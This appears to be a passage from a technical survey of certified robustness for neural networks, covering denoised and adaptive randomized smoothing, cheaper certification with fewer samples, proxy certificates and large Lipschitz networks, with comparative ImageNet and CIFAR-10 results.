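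Another option is to adapt the classifier to denoised images, but some of these no longer show the original object. If denoising turns a cat into a convincing picture of a dog, training the classifier to label that picture "cat" teaches it a false association.

In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) use the classifier to filter its own training data. Denoised images that it classifies correctly count as faithful and enter the training loss. If it misclassifies every denoised version of a picture, training uses only the version with the highest score for the correct class. They repeat this selection throughout training because the classifier gets better at recognizing denoised images. A second loss trains the classifier on adversarially altered images, but only for pictures whose denoised versions all passed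 the filter. When they removed this restriction in a CIFAR-10 experiment with σ = 1.0, clean accuracy fell from 48% to 11%.

The filter cannot distinguish a hallucinated image from a faithful one that is hard for the classifier, so it may exclude hard images and bias training towards easy ones. In the same CIFAR-10 experiment, training without the filter gave higher clean accuracy (52.4% against 48.1%) but lower certified accuracy at radius 1.5 (21.9% against 23.7%).

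Training with this method takes little compute. The ImageNet classifier has 87 million parameters, less than a third as many as BEiT. Training leaves those parameters unchanged and adds only small correction matrices with 0.9 million parameters in total.

### The best ImageNet figures

The next table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet. One-step denoising appears twice because Xiao and colleagues reran it with the same diffusion model and classifier.

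| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-step denoising, original figures | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| One-step denoising, rerun by Xiao and colleagues | 74.0% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| DensePure | 77.8% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 42.2% | 25.8% |
| DiffSmooth | 77.2% | 63.2% | 53.0% | 37.6% | 24.8% |
| Confidence-aware fine-tuning | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% | – |

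DensePure has the highest certified accuracy at every radius in the table. Its lead over DiffSmooth at radius 0.5 is only three images, since both papers tested 500. Jang and colleagues say their results beat all existing methods at every radius, but their main comparison leaves out DensePure and DiffSmooth. At each radius they tested, one of those two had already reported a higher certified accuracy. At 2.5, for example, DiffSmooth has 31.4% and their confidence-aware fine-tuning has 30.7%.

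Comparisons between papers are unreliable at this level of detail. The rerun of one-step denoising scored 9 points higher than the original at radius 1.5, more than the choice of test images would normally explain. DensePure's gain at that radius is about 8 points over the rerun, rather than 16 over the original. Denoising methods are nonetheless no longer behind at large radii, since DensePure and DiffSmooth both exceed the 23.4% that the specially trained ensemble reached at radius 3.0.

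### One classifier for small and large radii

Each row of the table combines results from three noise levels, so no single classifier achieves all the figures in a row. Jeong and Shin (2023) point out in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* that combining results this way assumes the best noise level for each image is already known. They built a classifier that chooses the level itself.

Their method starts with the heaviest noise. If one class gets more than half the votes, that class is the answer. If not, the method tries the next lower level, and it abstains if no level produces a majority. An attacker can change the answer in two ways: by taking away the majority at the level where the method stopped, or by creating a majority for another class at a heavier level. Suppose the method stops at level σ_k with vote share p, and the strongest rival at a heavier level σ_j has share r_j.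 The certified radius is then the smallest of

σ_k · Φ⁻¹(p) and σ_j · Φ⁻¹(1 − r_j) for every heavier level j.

For example, suppose no class has a majority at σ = 1.0, but the correct class gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25. The lighter noise alone would give a radius of 0.58. But if a wrong class has 40% of the votes at σ = 1.0, a perturbation of length 0.25 might give it a majority, so the radius is only 0.25.

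The method therefore works best if the heavy-noise classifier is undecided, rather than confidently wrong, about images it cannot recognize. Jeong and Shin encouraged this by fine-tuning the diffusion model. They rewarded reconstructions that the classifier labeled correctly and penalized the model when two noisy copies of an image both led to the same wrong label.

In ImageNet tests of the multi-level method, one-step denoising at σ = 1.0 had a clean accuracy of 30.6%. The multi-level method raised this to 72.5%, and raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 12.6% to 14.1%. At small radii, it still certifies fewer images than one-step denoising with less noise. At radius 0.5, it certified 44.0% of images, compared with 61.4% for one-step denoising at σ = 0.25.

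### Models that answer in sentences

Vision-language models take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. Randomized smoothing cannot count their answers directly, because two noisy copies of an image rarely produce exactly the same sentence, and hardly any answer would get more than one vote.

Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, add an "oracle", typically another language model, that sorts the answers into categories. The categories are harmful and harmless for content moderation, and possible actions, such as moving forward or opening the gripper, for a robot controlled by a vision-language model. For general questions, the oracle compares each new answer with the earlier ones and groups those that mean the same. The group with the most votes supplies the final answer.

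If the oracle labels each answer independently, it can count as part of f, and Cohen et al.'s theorem applies without further assumptions. The certificate then says that the oracle's majority verdict will not change. Seferis and colleagues want a stronger statement, about whether the answers really are harmless, so they have to allow for the oracle's mistakes. Suppose there are two categories, a share p of the answers is truly harmless, and the oracle mislabels a share ε of each category. The share it labels harmless is

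q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε,

and therefore

p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε).

In practice, q is a lower bound estimated from the votes. If q = 0.90 and ε = 0.05, p is 0.944, and the certified radius rises from 1.28σ to 1.59σ. Correcting for the errors enlarges the radius because they move the vote closer to an even split. If the error rate is unknown but below one half, q itself is provably a safe lower bound for p whenever q exceeds one half.

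That result depends on the oracle making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose 60% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle labels all of these correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. It then labels 72% of all answers harmless, which gives a certified radius of 0.58σ when the true share supports only 0.25σ. Moderation models can easily make one kind of mistake more often than the other. Overestimating ε also makes the correction formula unsafe, because a larger ε gives a larger radius.

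Grouping answers by meaning can also violate the confidence bound's assumption that votes are independent, because the group an answer joins may depend on which answers came before it. Fixing the categories in advance, as in moderation, avoids this problem.

The certificate covers changes to the image while the prompt stays fixed. This is relevant to attacks that hide a jailbreak in an image, where a model that refuses a harmful request should keep refusing however the attacker alters the image within the radius. It does not protect against an attacker who rewrites the request. In the moderation setting, the smoothed system also returns only a verdict, not an answer.

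A denoiser may hurt such a model's performance more than it hurts a classifier's. One-step denoising blurs fine detail, and many-step denoising adds detail that wasn't in the original image. A classifier can often recognize a dog without the original detail, but a model that has to read a street sign or count small objects probably needs it. ImageNet accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well these models would work on denoised images.

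### Text needs a different kind of noise

Gaussian noise suits images because pixel values can change slightly, whereas words have no intermediate values. Seferis and colleagues suggest adding the noise to a prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its words inside the model, and leave changes to characters and words for future work. Such a certificate covers small shifts in the embeddings. Replacing one word can shift them a lot, so the radius does not directly measure how many words an attacker may change.

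The alternative is to randomize the words themselves. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) cites two text methods: SAFER, which certifies against word substitutions, and another that masks words at random.

A simple certificate for masking shows how the argument changes. Take a text of L words, keep k of them at random and hide the rest. If an attacker replaces r words, the classifier's input is unaffected whenever all r are hidden. The probability of this is

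C(L − r, k)/C(L, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The vote share of any class can therefore change by at most Δ = 1 − C(L − r, k)/C(L, k), and the top class keeps its majority if its share exceeds ½ + Δ.

If the classifier receives 10 words of a 100-word text, Δ is 0.27 for three replaced words, so a vote share above 77% is enough to certify the prediction. Six replaced words require almost 98%, and no vote share can certify seven. Giving the classifier fewer words would allow more replacements but make the text harder to classify, the same trade-off that σ creates for images.

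## 2022 to 2026: adapting the noise and reducing the number of samples

Denoisers improved the base classifier but did not solve two practical problems with randomized smoothing. The user usually has to pick one noise level σ for all inputs, although different images do best with different levels, and each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network. Since 2022, several groups have tried to adapt the noise to the input or to certify with far fewer runs. Only some of these methods keep Cohen et al.'s guarantee for each input.

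### One noise level for every image

Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results show the trade-off. Of their three networks, the one with σ = 0.25 has the highest certified accuracy at radius 0.5, the one with σ = 0.50 at radius 1.0, and the one with σ = 1.00 at radius 2.0.

The best σ also differs between images. The radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and p_A usually falls as σ grows. Suppose one image gets 99.9% of the votes at σ = 0.25, 95% at 0.50 and 60% at 1.00. Its radii are 0.77, 0.82 and 0.25, so the middle level is best. A harder image that gets 90%, 70% and less than 50% has radii of 0.32 and 0.26 at the first two levels and no certificate at the third, so the lowest level is best. Sun and colleagues computed the best level for each CIFAR-10 test image and found that it varied widely between 0.125 and 1.0.

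### Why σ can't simply follow the image

Computing the radius at several noise levels for each input and keeping the largest breaks the proof. The proof compares the votes around x and x′ under the same σ, but when an attacker moves x to x′, the largest radius there may come from a different σ.

A one-dimensional example shows the failure. Let f return class A between −1 and 1 and class B elsewhere, and let the rule choose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2. At x = 0, A gets 95% of the votes and a radius of 0.85 with σ = 0.5, while B gets 62% of the votes and a radius of 0.60 with σ = 2. The rule therefore picks σ = 0.5 and returns A with a radius of 0.85. But at x = 0.4, the radius for A with σ = 0.5 is 0.59, while the radius for B with σ = 2 is 0.63. The rule switches to σ = 2 and returns B, even though x = 0.4 is well within the supposedly certified radius around x = 0.

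Lyu and colleagues point out that a 2022 method by Alfarra and colleagues, which tunes σ to each test input, is unsound for this reason. One version avoids the problem by dividing the input space into regions as test images arrive and storing a fixed σ for each. Its answers depend on which images came earlier, and it can't process images in parallel.

In 2022, Súkeník and colleagues let σ vary gradually with the input. Their certificates are valid, but σ can hardly vary at all, because the length of a high-dimensional noise vector is a precise indicator of σ. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, that length is about 97 and varies by only about 0.18 from draw to draw. Raising σ by 1% increases the length by almost 1, so an observer can tell noisy images at the two levels apart almost perfectly. A certificate based only on vote shares must allow for a base classifier that makes this distinction.

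### Dual Randomized Smoothing

Sun and colleagues found a simpler condition in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. The choice of σ may depend on the input in any way at all, as long as it stays constant near the input being certified. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier at that σ has a certified radius of R_c, then the answer is constant within

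R = min(R_σ, R_c).

They prove this with the Lipschitz argument of Salman and colleagues, but it also follows directly from Cohen et al.'s theorem. Within R_σ, the method is identical to ordinary smoothing with a single σ.

To certify that the choice is constant, they treat it as a classification problem and smooth it too:

1. Add noise at a fixed level σ_e to many copies of the image. A second network, the estimator, votes on each copy for one of the allowed levels, such as 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0.
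2. Run CERTIFY on these votes. The winner is the noise level for this image, and the radius is R_σ.
3. Run CERTIFY on the classifier at the chosen level to get the class and R_c.
4. Return the class and the smaller radius.

Suppose σ_e = 1.0 and 97% of the estimator's votes go to σ = 0.5. Then R_σ is 1.88. If the classifier gives the top class 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5, R_c is 1.16, and this is the final radius. If only 80% of the estimator's votes went to σ = 0.5, R_σ would be 0.84, and that would be the final radius instead.

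Either run of CERTIFY can fail, so each gets half of the allowed failure probability α. Halving α reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 with σ = 1, 100,000 draws and an estimated 99% vote.

The estimator learns from training images whose radius at each noise level Sun and colleagues had computed with only 100 draws. The choice of level matters more for some images than for others. If the three radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, only the middle level is useful, but if they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, all three work about equally well. The training target therefore weights each level in proportion to e^R, where R is the radius at that level. The middle level gets 71% of the weight in the first case and 36% in the second.

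The next table shows clean accuracy and certified accuracy at three radii for the method, for one-step denoising at a fixed σ, and for Jeong and Shin's multi-level method, which starts with the heaviest noise and moves to lighter noise if no class has a majority.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | ImageNet clean | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
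| σ = 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | – | – | – | – |
| σ = 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Multi-level | 76.5% | 39.2% | 21.3% | 5.3% | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 70.5% | 45.3% | 24.7% | 6.7% | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize their relative gains over the multi-level method. On CIFAR-10, these are 15.6% at radius 0.5, 20.0% at 0.75 and 15.7% at 1.0, or 3 to 6 percentage points. On ImageNet, they are 8.6% at 0.5, 17.1% at 1.0 and 9.1% at 1.5, or 3 to 7 points, but the multi-level method is 8 points ahead at 2.0.

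A fixed σ works better when the radius that matters is known in advance. The best fixed σ for each radius beats the dual method at every listed radius on ImageNet and at radii up to 1.25 on CIFAR-10, even though Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the dual method's classifier but not the fixed-σ classifiers. The dual method helps when a single classifier has to cover a wide range of radii.

The method's weak point is probably the estimator, which has to work under the heaviest noise. Certifying a radius of 2.0 with σ_e = 1.0 requires at least 97.7% of the estimator's votes to agree, in addition to the classifier's own vote. Adding more noise levels makes the estimator's task harder. In a CIFAR-10 test with an unmodified classifier, adding σ = 0.75 to the three levels lowered certified accuracy at every radius.

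Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds with 10,000 draws for each stage, compared with 14.1 seconds for ordinary smoothing. Preparing the estimator's training data for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

### Adaptive Randomized Smoothing

The dual method requires a proof that a perturbation can't change its first decision. Adaptive Randomized Smoothing, published in 2024 by Lyu and colleagues, including Lecuyer, lets that decision vary and limits how much it can reveal about the input. It uses the formulation of differential privacy from which Lyu and colleagues also derived the exact radius.

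In that formulation, Gaussian noise at level σ makes two images a distance D apart as hard to tell apart as two standard bell curves whose centres are μ = D/σ apart. Now suppose an observer sees the results of two noisy steps. Dong and colleagues proved that the combined separation is

μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²),

even if the second step depends on the result of the first. This is because the second step's fresh noise limits its evidence to μ₂, whatever the first step returned. For k steps with noise levels σ₁, …, σ_k, the certified radius is therefore

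R = (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) / (2√(1/σ₁² + … + 1/σ_k²)).

Here p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes when the whole procedure runs from start to finish with fresh noise.

Two steps at σ = 0.71 give the same radius as one step at σ = 0.5. Averaging two independent noisy copies of the image at σ = 0.71 also gives one copy at σ = 0.5, so splitting the noise loses no information about the image. Adapting the second step to the first therefore doesn't reduce the radius for a given vote share.

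Lyu and colleagues use two steps to certify against ℓ∞ perturbations, where ordinary smoothing is weak because the certified radius shrinks as the number of pixels grows. The first step adds noise to the image, and a small network uses the noisy copy to predict a mask with a weight between 0 and 1 for each input value. The second step multiplies the original image by the mask and adds noise again. The base classifier then classifies a weighted average of the two noisy images.

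Suppose the mask keeps a quarter of the values and blanks out the rest. An attacker who can change every value by r could create a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of r√d in the full image, but the mask halves that norm. The second step therefore needs only half the noise, which makes the part of the image that matters clearer. This doesn't help against ℓ2 attacks, because the attacker could concentrate the whole perturbation on values that the mask keeps.

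The benefit depends on how much of the image is irrelevant to the task. In a test of whether the mouth was slightly open in photographs of faces, the method raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 79.3% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.004, about one grey level, with σ = 0.5. On ImageNet, with the same σ, the increase at radius 0.001 was only from 48.9% to 50.5%. Objects in ImageNet photographs vary more in size and position, and their surroundings often help to identify them, so there is probably less to mask. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took about twice as long as with ordinary smoothing.

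Others have since applied the composition rule to longer procedures. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) starts a diffusion model from pure noise and guides it toward the input through a series of noisy steps. It uses privacy filters, which allow the noise level to be set at each step as long as the total privacy loss stays below a limit fixed in advance. Khilji and colleagues apply the rule to programs that run for a fixed number of steps, in which the attacker can choose each perturbation after seeing earlier results.

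### How much radius fewer draws cost

Certification also requires running the network on many noise samples. Using fewer samples lowers σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)), the largest radius that CERTIFY can return. In *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024) measured how much the certified radius shrinks in practice, using Cohen and colleagues' public networks. The table shows the largest possible radius and the average certified radius for σ = 1.00 and α = 0.001.

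| Draws | Ceiling | Average radius, CIFAR-10 | Average radius, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.70σ | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.50σ | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | – | – |

Reducing the number of draws from 10,000 to 1,000 shrinks the average radius by 13% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on ImageNet. With 100 draws, about half of the radius remains. Certificates from these smaller samples are as reliable as those from 100,000 draws because the confidence bound accounts for the sample size.

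Seferis and colleagues also derive a rule of thumb. The confidence bound lies below p_A by about z√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n), where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. They insert this into an approximation of Φ⁻¹ and average over a typical spread of p_A values. The share of the average radius that is lost is then roughly

1.64z/√n to 2z/√n,

whatever the noise level. For 1,000 draws, this is 16% to 20%.

Using fewer draws sharply reduces certified accuracy at large radii, which the average doesn't show. With σ = 0.25 and 1,000 draws, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.62, so certified accuracy at radius 0.75 is zero, however robust the network is. Few draws are enough to certify small radii, but large radii require many draws or a larger σ.

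*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) assigns each image its own number of samples, because using fewer samples reduces the certified radius much more for some images than for others.

### Stopping once the votes are clear

Often the user needs to know only whether the radius is at least some value r. For a clear image, a few dozen votes can be enough to decide this. But the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid only for a number of votes fixed in advance, so one can't recompute it after every vote and stop when it is high enough. Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a misleading result.

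Voráček's 2024 paper on statistical estimation uses confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. One way to build them is to imagine a gambler who bets that p_A is high enough to certify the radius. Certifying a radius of r = 0.5 with σ = 0.5 requires p_A to exceed p₀ = 0.841. The gambler starts with one dollar and guesses a value p above p₀. Each vote for A multiplies the money by p/p₀, and each vote for another class multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − p₀). If p_A is at most p₀, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. The program can therefore stop and certify the radius as soon as the gambler has $1,000.

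If the gambler guesses p_A correctly, this takes about 50 votes when p_A is 0.99 and about 24,000 when it is 0.85. Most of the computation therefore goes to images whose p_A is close to the threshold.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports that Voráček's method reduced the time per image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 124 to 25 seconds on ImageNet. The method keeps the full guarantee for each input, and its certified accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of ordinary sampling at each radius.

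### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

Other methods avoid most of the noisy runs by predicting their results. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts, but does not prove that its predictions are safe. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing (LBS), from April 2026, approximates the vote from the network's behaviour at the original image.

Let φ(x) be the output of all layers except the last, W the weights of the last layer, and J the matrix of slopes of φ at x. LBS works as follows:

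1. Run the network once and compute φ(x) and J.
2. Approximate the features of a noisy copy by φ(x) + Jz, where z is the noise. The raw class scores are then approximately Gaussian with mean Wφ(x) and covariance σ²WJJᵀWᵀ, plus terms for uncertainty about W.
3. Replace the resulting distribution of softmax scores with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
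4. Draw 100,000 lists from it and count how often class A has the highest probability. Compute a Clopper-Pearson bound from the count and insert it into the radius formula.

The draws in the last step take little computation because they don't involve the network. LBS took 0.7 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 seconds on ImageNet. On a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer, it cut the time for one compact network from 691 seconds to 1.4.

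*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* calls its result a formal robustness guarantee, but the proofs don't support this. The confidence bound accounts only for the error from drawing a finite number of lists. With high probability, it is a lower bound on the probability that A comes first under the Dirichlet distribution, but Cohen et al.'s theorem requires a lower bound on p_A, the probability that the actual network returns A under noise.

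These probabilities differ because of two approximations, the Dirichlet step and the linear step. A theorem bounds the error of the Dirichlet step when the covariance of the scores is small, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, and the radius is not adjusted for the error. The linear step has no error bound. Its approximation, φ(x) + Jz, is justified for small z, but on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 the noise has a length of about 28, half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one.

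If LBS sampled the Gaussian scores directly, its radius would be a valid certificate for the linear approximation made at x and held fixed. But LBS makes a new approximation at an altered image x′, and the theorem doesn't relate the two approximations. Because of the Dirichlet step, the radius isn't guaranteed even for the fixed approximation.

In the experiments, the error was sometimes large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary sampling at σ = 0.5 certified the correct class for 8.4% of images at radius 0, where certification requires only proof that the class has a majority under noise. The LBS figure was 85.4%. With 100,000 direct draws, sampling misses a real majority only if p_A is barely above one half. So for most of the 77% of images that make up the difference, the correct class almost certainly has no majority, and the LBS lower bound on p_A is wrong. On ImageNet,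 the figures were 0.4% for sampling and 67.0% for LBS. LBS may be a useful fast estimate of robustness for some networks, but its accuracy figures aren't comparable with certified accuracy.

### Proxy certificates

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, also replace the computationally demanding certificate with a fast test, but they prove an upper bound on the test's average failure rate over many inputs. The test, called a proxy certificate, adds noise to the input once, runs the network, and approves the prediction if the predicted class's score exceeds a threshold λ, whose choice affects how often the test fails.

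They choose it with 200 to 500 unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive, and run the full certificate on each for the chosen radius r. If an image passes, no perturbation within r can change its label, so a false approval is impossible. The danger comes from images that fail the full certificate but get a high score from the network. With n images, λ is the lowest threshold for which

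(1 + number of failed images that the test approves)/(n + 1) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ),

where a is the tolerated rate of false approvals, typically 5%. The right-hand side is lower than a because an attacker can also raise the chance of approval. By the inequality in Cohen et al.'s proof, a perturbation of length r can raise a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ) to at most a.

This correction restricts the method to small radii. With σ = 0.5 and a = 5%, the right-hand side is 2.7% at r = 0.14 and 0.4% at r = 0.5. At r = 0.75, it is 0.08%, but with 500 images the left-hand side can't fall below 1/501 (about 0.2%), so nothing can pass the test. Zargarbashi and colleagues' main results therefore have no entry for r = 0.75.

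The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet for a ResNet-50 with σ = 0.5. For the proxy, certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and that pass the test.

| Radius | Full certificate, 2,000 runs | Proxy, 51 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.14 | 56.1% | 48.5% |
| 0.25 | 53.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 47.6% | 28.0% |
| 0.75 | 41.1% | – |

The test uses only one of the 51 runs. The other 50 determine the label by majority vote, so the total number of runs falls by a factor of 39. Calibrating with 20,000 draws per calibration image takes more computation but makes the test less conservative. With a denoiser and a larger classifier, it raised the share of images approved at radius 0.5 from 37.5% to 49.8% and allowed some to be approved at 0.75.

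The guarantee is that, on average, an attacker using any perturbations within r can change the label of at most 5.1% of inputs and still have them approved. The limit is 5.1% rather than 5% because the full certificates used in calibration can themselves be wrong. The average is also taken over the choice of calibration images, so an unlucky set can lead to a higher rate.

An approval therefore proves nothing about any one image. The guarantee limits false approvals to 5% of all images, not 5% of approved images. At radius 0.5, the test approves 29% of images, so the guarantee would allow about one approval in six to be false, although the measured rate was far lower. Errors can concentrate in particular classes, and the guarantee does not hold if the incoming images differ from the calibration set.

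Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the test to monitor large systems or to decide when to run the full certificate. If the full certificate runs only on inputs that the test rejects, the average at r = 0.14 is 829 runs per image. The rejected inputs get an individual guarantee, while the approved inputs have only the average guarantee. *RRISE* uses a related calibration step to turn a surrogate network's predictions into conservative radii.

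The average guarantee assumes that the attacker can alter images but not choose which clean images arrive. An attacker who finds one image on which the test fails can submit it repeatedly. Cohen et al.'s certificate does not need this assumption, because it is computed separately for each input with fresh noise.

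## 2021 to 2026: deterministic certificates catch up in scale

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives an ordinary network only a tiny certified radius. From 2021 on, several groups built networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1. Such a network certifies an image in a single run, while smoothing usually needs thousands. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled the approach to 2 billion parameters. Its networks have the highest certified accuracy of any Lipschitz network on ImageNet, but still certify far fewer images than smoothed classifiers.

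### One run per certificate

If a network has a Lipschitz constant of 1, moving the image by a distance D moves the list of class scores by at most D. Suppose "cat" has a score of 0.9, "dog" has 0.5, and all other classes are lower. The smallest change that produces a tie lowers "cat" by 0.2 and raises "dog" by 0.2, which moves the scores by √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28. So no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below 0.28 can change the answer. This is the Lipschitz certificate m/(√2·L), where m is the margin between the top two scores (here 0.4) and L is the Lipschitz constant (here 1).

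A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's slope is limited. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

### Orthogonal weight matrices

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. Dividing the matrix by this number makes the constant 1, but the matrix may still shrink other directions. Suppose one layer preserves lengths in one direction and halves them in another, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 1, but together they halve every length, so the true constant is 0.5. The certificate still divides by 1, which makes the radius half as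 large as it could be, and this loss grows with every layer.

An orthogonal matrix preserves all lengths, so a stack of orthogonal layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A ReLU between the layers shrinks the signal by setting negative values to zero, so many of these networks instead use functions that preserve its length, such as sorting the values in pairs.

### Why ImageNet was difficult

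An orthogonal matrix generally stops being orthogonal after an ordinary training step. Adding a penalty keeps it only approximately orthogonal, so most groups instead trained unconstrained parameters and computed an orthogonal matrix from them. This adds work to every forward and backward pass, and convolutions often required Fourier transforms as well. According to Hu and colleagues, most systems therefore stayed at or below 32 million parameters. These systems often underfitted even CIFAR-100, and larger versions soon stopped improving.

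The limit on the slope also makes training harder. Setting the Lipschitz constant to 1 is partly a choice of units, since multiplying all scores by 10 multiplies both the margin and the constant by 10 and leaves the radius unchanged. But it does change the usual training loss. With 1,000 classes, a lead of 1.41 over every other class certifies a radius of 1.0, but the softmax function gives the correct class a probability of only 0.4%, so the loss is almost as high as for a random guess. Designers can compensate by dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. *LiST* (2026) treats the temperature as part of the Lipschitz constant and argues that fixing the constant at 1 often prevents a network from producing large margins.

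### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, published in January 2026, trains the orthogonal matrices directly. Each step multiplies the current matrix X by a small rotation,

X_new = X · exp(A),

where A is computed from the gradient and satisfies Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is always a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but large networks train with small steps, for which I + A + A²/2 is a very good approximation. For a rotation by 0.01 radians in a plane, it changes lengths by about one part in 800 million. Larger steps get one or two more terms, and the largest get the exact exponential. After each pass through the training data, the program replaces every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, so the errors can't build up.

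The second change removes convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign, so LipNeXt uses plain shifts instead. In each block, an orthogonal matrix mixes the channels, a sixteenth of them shift by one position in each of four directions, and the transposed matrix reverses the mixing. The block then applies another orthogonal matrix and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. The shifts have no trainable parameters, but without them no information could pass between positions, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

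Hu and colleagues tested on ImageNet at two radii, 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1.0, and trained separate networks for each. At radius 1.0, the network with 2 billion parameters has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, and the network with 1 billion parameters has 40.2% and 21.1%. At radius 0.14, the larger network has 57.0% and 41.2%, and the smaller one has 55.9% and 40.3%.

The gain of 8 points at radius 1.0 is over LiResNet, the only earlier network in the comparison with a result at that radius. LiResNet has 51 million parameters and certified 14.2%. At radius 0.14, the best earlier result came from BRONet, which has 86 million parameters. It certified 37.6% when trained on ImageNet alone and 40.7% with additional images from a diffusion model. LipNeXt beat that 40.7% by only half a point with more than 20 times as many parameters, though it did not use generated images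 on ImageNet. Clean accuracy improved more, from 52.3% to 57.0%.

LipNeXt keeps improving with size. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes, doubling the width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 26.2%, and doubling it again raised it to 30.0%. Adding layers beyond 32 helped little.

### Comparison with smoothing on ImageNet

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt's accuracy only with that of other Lipschitz networks. The table adds smoothing results from earlier sections and gives clean accuracy in brackets where available.

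| Method | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 1.0 | Extra data | Parameters | Runs per certificate | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 35.0% (45.6%) | 14.2% (18.8%) | None | 51 million | 1 | Deterministic |
| BRONet | 40.7% (52.3%) | – | Generated images | 86 million | 1 | Deterministic |
| LipNeXt | 41.2% (57.0%) | 22.4% (41.0%) | None | 2 billion | 1 | Deterministic |
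| Smoothed ResNet-50, σ = 0.5 | 56.1% | 37% (57%) | None | 26 million | 2,000 at 0.14, 100,000 at 1.0 | Probabilistic |
| One-step denoising | at least 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | Classifier's pretraining images | 857 million | 10,000 | Probabilistic |
| DensePure | at least 77.8% | 67.0% | Classifier's pretraining images | 857 million | 4 million | Probabilistic |

The entries marked "at least" are certified accuracies at radius 0.5. They are lower bounds for radius 0.14, since any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.14. The smoothed ResNet-50 result at 0.14 comes from Zargarbashi and colleagues, and the one at 1.0 comes from Cohen and colleagues.

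Smoothing is well ahead at both radii. Extra training data can't explain its lead, because the ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet and still beats LipNeXt by about 15 points at each radius. Cohen and colleagues' 2019 network certified 49% of images at radius 0.5, more than LipNeXt certifies at radius 0.14.

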